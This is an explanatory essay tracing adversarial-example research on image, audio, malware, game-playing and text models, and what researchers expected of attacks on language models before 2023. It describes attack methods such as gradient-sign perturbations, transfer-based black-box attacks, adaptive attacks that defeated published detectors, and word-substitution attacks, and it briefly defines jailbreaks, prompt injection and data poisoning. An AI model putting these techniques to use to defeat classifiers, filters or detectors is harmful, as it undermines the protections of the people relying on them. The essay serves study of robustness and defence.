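# What adversarial-examples researchers expected of attacks on language models before 2023

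## What had research on adversarial images established by 2022?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned systems behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Its early targets included spam filters. Ian Goodfellow (2016), who did much of the early work, showed a timeline in a lecture that starts with a 2004 paper on fooling one. From 2013 the field grew quickly around image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and output a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Developers train these programs rather than writing their rules by hand. They take a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights on many labelled pictures until most of the labels come out right. By about 2013 the best networks matched people on several standard tests. Odd mistakes became interesting only then, because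 mistakes had been normal before.

We have to read what the people who studied these mistakes wrote at the time to learn whether they expected language models to fail in the same way. To understand it, readers need some of the field's vocabulary and some knowledge of how badly attempts to defend image classifiers had gone.

### Two definitions

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write a 2013 paper, and he never thought the field had agreed on its meaning. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which he co-wrote, introduced a broad definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. He preferred this definition in the written version of a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. The input need not resemble a normal one. Goodfellow counted his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a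 state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". It qualified because he had gone out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model. The attack need not succeed either, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and there would be nothing to measure.

The narrow definition starts from an input that the model handles correctly and allows the attacker only a slight change to it, called a perturbation. Goodfellow had used this definition himself in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an undated post for the website KDnuggets, and most papers on defences adopted it, often implicitly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used the broad definition and called the narrower work the "perturbation defense" literature.

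A message that a user writes from scratch to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot is an adversarial example in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because it doesn't alter an existing input. A 2018 claim that adversarial examples posed little practical danger may therefore have been only about slightly altered photographs.

### How an attack works

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one set of pictures, the network labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. A classifier still identified about half of a set of handwritten digits when noise had made them barely readable, but designed changes roughly a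 sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

The attacker's problem has a compact form. Let x be the image, written as a list of numbers, and y its correct label. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a perturbation d of the image that makes the loss large:

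maximise L(x + d, y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is a norm, a measure of how big the change is, and ε is the attacker's budget. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the common choices: L0 counts the pixels that change, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of this kind is an Lp bound. (Whether real attackers would respect one became a dispute of its own.)

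Exact solutions are out of reach for most networks, but a crude approximation does surprisingly well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

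d = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A simple example shows why such tiny changes are enough. A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. If inputs range from 0 to 1, that is two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights, each by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 changes add 1. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, and its label changes from "not a cat" to "cat".

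Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by only about 0.03. In general, an adversarial change shifts the score by εmn, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image even if the change to each pixel stays fixed. With 100,000 inputs and the same weights, the score would move by 100.

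Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by at most 0.25, and one type of network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those answers. Later attackers mostly used projected gradient descent, a slower and stronger version that takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit on pixel changes.

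### What the attacker knows

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and everything else about it, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Papers used "black-box" loosely, and Goodfellow complained in 2018 that many of them actually studied something between the two.

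The fast gradient sign method needs a model's gradient, but keeping the weights secret offers only limited protection because of transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on the first half, enlarged somewhat, produced 43% errors in a network trained on the second half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, the error rate was only 5.9%, so transfer was real but far from automatic.

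Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned transfer into a practical method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns, trains a substitute model to reproduce them, and then runs a white-box attack on the substitute. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting images. The researchers had set up these models on their own accounts, and nobody relied on them as products. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the attack to services whose learning technique the attackers did not know. Amazon's service turned out to use logistic regression, a much older and simpler method than a deep network.

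### Defences and what happened to them

Adversarial training, the most durable and most obvious defence, means attacking the model during training and teaching it the right label for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their MNIST network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but only against the fast attack they had trained on. Attacks that used more computation still succeeded.

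Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea on a firmer footing. They wrote it as a problem in two layers. The inner layer is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer layer is the developer's search for weights that keep the loss low even then:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(x + d, y) ]

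"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used projected gradient descent to find the altered images it trained on. It reported robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a specified attack. This was above 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where undefended networks of the time reached about 95% on unaltered pictures. The paper concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited the public to attack its models. That conclusion was among the most optimistic in this literature, and it had some basis. A year later, Goodfellow described the MNIST model as highly robust after months of public scrutiny, but he added that this held only for the L∞ bound used in training, and that attackers who measured the size of a change by a different norm could break the model.

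Making image models more robust also made them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow worked through one case from 2018 and found that a leading defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was worth its loss of accuracy only if at least about 7.1% of incoming images were adversarial. The loss has since shrunk, but *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image models with ordinary ones, still finds a substantial gap, especially on harder datasets.

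Most other defences failed against determined attackers, partly because in realistic settings the defender has to commit first. The attacker can then respond with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can train on its output and usually wins. Three papers, all co-authored by Nicholas Carlini, document how defences fared against adaptive attacks.

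Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose any. Six of the ten did significantly worse than claimed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, trained on adversarial examples as an extra class, caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it, but when the attacker accounted for it, every attack succeeded with perturbations about 10% larger.

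In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance through randomness or a step with no well-defined slope. OpenAI's 2017 post had already explained that hiding the gradient makes a model's weaknesses harder to find but doesn't remove them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. The averaged attack reduced its accuracy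 from 32.8% to zero. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training, and Mądry's kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

By 2020 it had become harder to blame the failures of defences on sloppy testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks in their evaluations had risen from nearly none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one using existing techniques. They had expected to fail against one of them, because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. But the inventors' own test attack wasted effort on fooling all of the system's detectors when it needed to fool only one. Correcting this lowered the defence's robust accuracy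 from 30% to 11%.

A defence counted as "circumvented" if its accuracy fell well below the published claim, even if not to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues noted that some of the underlying ideas might still have merit. They also chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, not at random. The ICLR study, however, covered every defence of its type at the conference, so a biased choice of weak targets cannot explain the pattern. Mathematical proofs guaranteed the robustness of some models, but only against perturbations within a particular norm and budget.

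### Language models and the evidence on expectations

Between 2019 and 2022, a language model was a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Given the opening of a text, it produced a continuation. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) worked this way. Researchers also trained language models further as classifiers, for example to label film reviews as positive or negative. Like an image classifier, a text classifier has a fixed list of labels, one of which is correct. The main technical difference is that an attacker can change a pixel's value very slightly, but has to swap, add or delete whole characters or words in a text. A universal trigger is one short piece of text that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different inputs.

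A chat model is a language model trained further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to follow instructions in conversation and to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. There is usually no original input that a jailbreak must stay close to, so the narrow definition rarely applies. In prompt injection, the model follows text from an untrusted source, such as a web page it is summarising, as if it were an instruction from the user or developer. Red teaming means attacking a system to find such failures before others do.

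Evidence of what the field expected has to come from text dated before 1 January 2023, by people who had worked on adversarial examples. Text from December 2022 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and anyone writing after that could already have watched people jailbreak it. Later recollections can show what happened afterwards, but they are poor evidence of what anyone foresaw. General statements can also be read too broadly. OpenAI's 2017 post, for example, concluded that many modern machine learning algorithms "can be broken in surprising ways". That description covers language models, but the post does not mention them, so treating it as a prediction about chat assistants is a later reader's inference.

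## Why did researchers expect every learned system to be vulnerable?

OpenAI's sweeping phrase was typical of the time. In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote in *Breaking things is easy*, the first post on their blog about machine learning security, that "most machine learning algorithms fail dramatically" against even a trivial adversary. They knew of many attacks but very few defences, and added, "We hope that by December 2017, we will have more effective defenses." Mądry and colleagues did publish a more effective defence within the year, their version of adversarial training, but most other defences kept failing. The post does not mention language models, but two of its examples involve text: spam written to evade a filter, and web pages designed to rank well in a search engine.

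Researchers expected every learned system to be vulnerable for three reasons. Attacks had worked on systems quite unlike image classifiers, the leading explanations did not depend on images, and from 2018 theorems covered all classifiers of a given kind. These reasons differ a lot in strength, and the theorems, which seem the most conclusive, have the most restrictive premises.

### Attacks beyond image classifiers

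Linear models were vulnerable too, which ruled out depth as the cause. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) tabulated how often digits altered to fool one model also fooled another, across deep networks and four older techniques. Every technique was vulnerable. When both models used the same technique, the attack succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time. Attacks did not always carry over to a different technique. Digits made for logistic regression, a linear model, fooled a support vector machine 91% of the time, but digits made for a decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no tests, fooled a deep network less than 1% of the time.

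A reinforcement-learning policy chooses actions, such as moves in a video game, and learns by trial and error which ones bring a high score. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four Atari games with three training algorithms and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Performance fell for every game and every algorithm. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by at least half. Attacks computed on a policy trained with one algorithm also hurt policies trained with another, though less. There had been some reason to think such transfer would fail and make policies harder to attack, because each policy collects its own training data as it plays, so two policies for the same game may have learned from very different experiences. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter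 of one brightness level, and saving the frame as an ordinary image erases it. An attacker could therefore exploit such extreme sensitivity only by feeding numbers straight into the network.

Speech recognition is closer to language than image classification is, because it outputs a string of characters instead of one label from a short list. An earlier attack called Houdini could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the real ones, and its inventors concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" for speech than for vision. Carlini and Wagner soon overturned this in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each, and made Mozilla's DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase exactly, every time. On average the added noise was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between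 a quiet room and a person talking. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech. The attack needed full access to the model and about an hour of computing per recording, and they did not test whether the altered audio still worked when played through a loudspeaker.

Malware detectors are the closest of these precedents to text. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked networks that classify programs as malicious or harmless. A program can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The altered file must still run and still do its damage, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explained, so the constraint is on what the input does rather than how it looks.

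These systems vary widely, but they aren't a random sample, because researchers chose targets they could run themselves and whose mistakes they could define. Defining a mistake sometimes took improvising. A video game has no label for the correct move, so Huang and colleagues treated the move the policy ranked highest as correct, which is reasonable only for policies that already play well.

### Explanations that did not depend on images

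The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up, is not specific to images. Huang and colleagues relied on it when they chose their attack, noting that deep models "often learn piece-wise linear functions with surprisingly large pieces". Language models consist largely of the same operations, so if the argument is sound, it applies to them too.

*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) disputed the linear account. It argued that the size of the push doesn't by itself determine whether an attack succeeds, because the input's distance from the decision boundary also matters. The attacker in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs could not have changed the label of an image that scored −5. If the scores of ordinary images also grow in proportion to the number of inputs, a larger image gives the attacker no advantage. This is a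 good objection to the linear account as a general proof, but logistic regression, a purely linear method, still failed on 92% of the digits made to attack it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot were themselves unsure how much depended on linearity, and thought that fixing it might expose another, equally troublesome weakness.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the model has correctly learned patterns that predict the label but that people do not perceive, and that the attacker alters those patterns.

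Their definitions make this precise. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation d for each input:

average of [ the minimum over allowed d of y · f(x + d) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

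A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, say of a cat, picked another class at random, say "dog", and altered the image slightly until a standard network labelled it "dog". They then stored the image with that label. Nearly every label in the resulting training set looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The network could only have learned from the small perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained real information about what distinguishes dogs from cats. In a companion experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build a training set with the non-robust features mostly removed. Ordinary training on that set produced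 a fairly robust model.

The account also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues called vulnerability a "fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm", which is about as close as the explanatory papers came to a claim about every learned system. In a footnote, they concede that vulnerability may have other causes too, and cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls this other kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the whole account, after comparing features across several training methods. The original claim covers text classifiers, which learn from labels supplied by people,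 but the dispute matters for language models, which learn mostly without such labels.

### One per cent of a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that high-dimensional geometry might be enough to explain adversarial examples. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), uses points on a sphere as data. It shows that if any kind of classifier makes errors on even a small, fixed share of the sphere, almost every point is close to an error.

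A point on a sphere of radius 1 in n = 10,000 dimensions is a list of 10,000 numbers whose squares add up to 1, so a typical number has a size of about 0.01. If the point is chosen at random, the first number very nearly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n = 0.01.

Now suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface. We want the arrangement of errors that is best for the defender, in which the average point is as far from an error as possible. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman had found it in 1977: the errors should form a cap, meaning all the points whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold t. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so

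t = 2.326 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0233

A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, and the cap of errors begins at t = 0.0233. The straight-line distance from such a point to the edge of the cap is √(2 − 2√(1 − t²)), which is also 0.0233 because t is so small. Two random points on the sphere are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the nearest error is about sixty times closer than another random point. Since 99% of points have a first coordinate above −0.0233, 99% of points lie within about 0.047 of an error. Any other arrangement of the errors would put points closer to an error on average.

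The paper gives two versions of the constant. The formula in its main text is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives the same 0.0233. The proof sketch in the appendix has an extra factor of √2, which would give 0.033. The exact distance above shows that the extra factor is wrong for small caps, and Gilmer and colleagues' own test with a million random points agrees with the version without it. The error doesn't affect their theorem, which they state only up to a constant.

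An inequality in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, provides a second check that does not rely on the normal approximation. Take any region that covers at least half of the sphere. The points within distance ε of it, measured along the surface, cover at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.029 this comes to just over 99%. It follows that the points within 0.029 of the error region must fill at least half of the sphere. Otherwise the remaining points would fill more than half, over 99% of the sphere would lie within 0.029 of them, and there would be no room left for an error region of 1%. Applying the inequality again to that half shows that at least 99% of the sphere lies within 0.058 of an error. This is slightly looser than 0.047, as a guaranteed bound should be.

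The result seems wrong because intuition comes from three dimensions. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface covers everything north of latitude 78.5°, which is 1.37 radii from the equator along the surface. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north, so a cap must reach almost to the equator to contain even 1% of the area. The same geometry explains why random noise is harmless. A random step of length 0.0233 changes the first coordinate by only about 0.0002, a hundredth of the way to the cap.

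The defender gains very slowly from better accuracy. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the threshold, from 2.33 to 4.75 standard deviations.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained real networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. They then trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Each network's errors were about as far away as the theorem allows for its error rate, so a defence could improve robustness on this data set only by reducing the error rate.

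But the theorem assumes that errors exist. With unlimited training data, one of the three designs learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of data to classify the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. Real images also differ from the sphere. On the MNIST digits, the error rate does not fix the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of 1.3, which made it far more fragile than geometry required. The estimate for Mądry's network, which made twice as many errors, was 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues write that there is "reason to be optimistic" about robustness, and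 that even if similar theorems held for real data, defence would only require models that make fewer errors.

### Theorems about any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with something more like photographs. They assumed that a generator produces the images, by taking d random numbers from a normal distribution and turning them into a picture. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small change in the numbers changes the picture by at most L times as much. Then, if no class contains more than half of the images, at least

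1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

of all images lie within a distance η of an image that the classifier labels differently. For η = 2L this is 83%. The typical image in this set-up has a size of about √d. With d = 10,000 and L = 1, a change of 2% of the image's size would therefore be enough for most images, against any classifier whatever.

"Any classifier" includes human eyesight. Fawzi and colleagues noted that if small changes do not fool people, then no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images, and the theorem has little force for those images. On CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that a change of 10% of an image's size is enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. For the adversarially trained network they tested, 0.2% was enough, and for ordinary networks about 0.02%. The theorem thus left room for classifiers fifty times as robust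 as the best one in the test. They also pointed out that the theorem bounds the norm of the change but does not establish whether a person would notice it.

Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for images whose pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. One of these is particularly relevant to text, because it limits the number of pixels that the attacker changes and not the size of each change. Let n be the number of pixels and k the number the attacker may change. Let U measure how concentrated a class is: the density of its images at the most crowded point, relative to images spread evenly over all possibilities. For any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the possible images, a random image is either misclassified already or open to attack with a probability of at least

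1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n)

With 10,000 pixels and U = 1, which describes random static, changing 300 pixels is enough for more than 99.9% of images. Real images are far more constrained than a class in which each pixel always stays within one half of its range. Even for that class, U is at least 2^10,000, and the formula guarantees nothing until the attacker may change more than 8,300 pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues rejected the popular view that a high number of dimensions itself makes systems vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning every pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the added dimensions leave the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. They also found that CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 against 3,136), which they attributed to the greater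 complexity of photographs. They called the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance. They still suspected that for complex images the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us". Opinion has not changed much since. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

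### Larger models

Two later results bear more directly on very large models, and they point in opposite directions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how many weights, or parameters, a model needs if it is to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved that a model which fits noisy data more closely than the noise warrants must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

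√(nd/p)

A model can fit n training examples with about n parameters. If the inputs have d dimensions, however, its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input, is then at least about √d, so small changes to the input can have large effects. To keep the constant at a fixed low level, the model needs about nd parameters, d times as many.

This result sets a minimum size for robust models but does not rule them out. Bubeck and Sellke estimated the minimum for ImageNet at 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that people had trained robustly for that task had between 0.1 and 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist "simply because" the networks were still too small, but described this discussion as highly speculative. Their estimate uses a guess at the effective number of dimensions in place of the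 number of pixels, and the theorem concerns fit to the training data, whereas the experiments had measured accuracy under attack on new images. Size is also only a necessary condition, so a large enough model may still be fragile. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) then argued that for less regular data, a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples might suffice. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use.

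GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was larger than the ImageNet estimate. That doesn't show it was large enough, because the required size grows with the amount of training data, and GPT-3 had learned from far more than ImageNet's 14 million examples. Whether size helped in practice has to be judged from evidence after 2022.

*SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) is a survey of large models that developers adapt to many tasks, with language models as its main example. "SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge". The survey's impossibility results concern poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the training data, and privacy leaks, in which the model reveals what it learned about individuals. They do not concern jailbreaks, although a reader today could easily take the alarming title for a prediction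 of them, because the survey appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that high accuracy requires an enormous number of parameters and an enormous amount of text from unvetted users, who all write differently. Training averages the influence of these users, and no method can estimate such an average both accurately and securely when the users differ greatly and the parameters far outnumber the data each user supplies. According to one bound cited in the survey, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to make the model fail on a given input is proportional to the size of the data set divided by the number of parameters, so a handful may be enough when parameters outnumber examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues added that they saw no clear reason why transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, should be a drastic exception.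 They explicitly expected language models to share a general weakness, but in how they train rather than in how they respond to a hostile prompt.

### "No one yet knows"

The researchers most closely associated with the broad claim were cautious about treating it as a law. In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that no one yet knew whether defence was "a theoretically hopeless endeavor" or whether the defender might end up with the upper hand, as in cryptography, where, under reasonable assumptions, a sender can reliably send a message that an attacker cannot read. They contrasted this with physical conflict, where it is much easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that can withstand one.

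They also addressed David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, which in its usual form does not show that all learning algorithms are equally vulnerable. Under the theorem, no algorithm does better than any other on unseen inputs when results are averaged over all possible data sets. That average includes data sets in which changing one pixel changes the correct label from cat to truck. Research on small perturbations assumes that such changes leave the correct label alone, so the theorem does not apply. They considered it an open question whether some adversarial version of it holds.

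Testing can show only that at least a certain number of inputs fail, because it tries particular inputs and counts the failures. Security requires a guarantee that at most a certain number fail, which researchers hoped verification would provide. In June 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot reviewed the first verification programs for neural networks in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. The earliest worked only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one could handle networks for ImageNet, but only with simplifying assumptions that an attacker might violate. All of them proved only that the label stays the same within a small neighbourhood of a particular input. They could not cover inputs that nobody had listed in advance, and Goodfellow and Papernot called the choice of neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary". They also raised the possibility that no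 verification system will ever succeed, because no model will ever be both fully robust and fully accurate.

A year later Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot still recommended verification as the way to end the arms race, and thought it could eventually give defenders a fundamental advantage. But they also thought it highly improbable that a learning algorithm could handle every possible input acceptably, because even a fairly short list of zeros and ones has more possible values than there are atoms in the universe. They hoped that as models improved, it might become impractical for an attacker to find the inputs that caused failures, especially without access to the model's internals.

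### From pictures to text

Several of the premises hold for text at least as well as for images. The space of possible inputs is vast, because twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences. Every language model makes mistakes. Training also reinforces any pattern that improves prediction, including patterns that no reader would notice.

Text differs from images most obviously in that its inputs are not continuous. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, concludes that the gradient-based attacks used on images therefore no longer apply. This is mainly an obstacle to one way of finding adversarial examples, and it does not show that none exist. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Following the gradient may lead to numbers that match no word,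 so the attacker has to search among the words nearby. Malware had already posed a similar problem. The geometric argument does not strictly need continuity either. The inequality behind the pixel-counting theorem also holds for lists of symbols, provided that each symbol is chosen independently of the rest. Real sentences are far from meeting that condition, as are photographs.

A more serious problem is that text has no distance measure under which small changes reliably preserve meaning. Goodfellow and Papernot defended small Lp bounds for images by arguing that people agree about the label of every image within them. But inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word and preserve it. A theorem showing that a classifier gives a different label to some sentence two words away would therefore not prove the classifier vulnerable, because the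 different label might be correct. The assumption that small changes preserve the right answer, which kept the "no free lunch" theorem from applying, has no simple equivalent for text.

All of the theorems about classifiers also assume that each input has one correct label. This holds for text classifiers but not for a program that continues a story, where thousands of continuations are acceptable and "the error region" is undefined. One can define it by choosing a property that the output must never have, such as containing a person's home address, and counting every input that produces such an output as an error. But if an attacker may write any text, the distance to the nearest error is irrelevant. The attacker only needs the error region to be non-empty and a way to find an input in it, so the sphere theorem doesn't help with this case. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot's simpler argument,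 that an imperfect model with so many possible inputs will almost certainly mishandle some of them, still applies. So does their hope that attackers might find it impractical to discover which ones.

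## What did attacks on text models before 2023 show?

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot hoped that attackers would find it impractical to discover the inputs on which a model fails. For text, this hope had some basis in 2016, because the search methods from image research did not work on words without changes. Researchers adapted the methods within about three years, and by 2019 a few fragments of nonsense could make GPT-2 produce racist text. Researchers disagreed about how much these attacks proved, because many of the attacks changed what the text meant.

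### Why words are harder to attack than pixels

A language model represents a word as a list of numbers called a word vector. An attacker who follows the gradient away from one word vector usually reaches a vector that matches no word, and has to find a real word instead.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they attacked a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Their network labelled film reviews as positive or negative and had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented by a vector of 128 numbers. For each number in a word's vector, the attack calculated whether raising or lowering it would weaken the current label. It then searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector differed from the original's most nearly in those directions.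 By replacing about 9 words in an average review of 71, the attack changed the network's label for all 2,000 reviews in the training set. The network had labelled all of these correctly before the attack, but it was right on only 78% of new reviews, and Papernot and colleagues did not report the attack's results on new reviews.

One of their examples shows a second difficulty. In a hostile review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network then labelled the review positive. The new sentence is ungrammatical, and its first word really is praise. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work. They concluded that recurrent networks were "not immune" to the weakness found in image classifiers, and that their approach applied to any network with recurrent parts, whatever its output. To support the second claim they attacked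 a small network that outputs a sequence of numbers instead of a label. The attacker's goal there was to bring the output within a tolerance Δ of a chosen sequence y*:

‖f(x + d) − y*‖ < Δ

This was an early step beyond classification, but they tried it only on artificial data and showed a single example.

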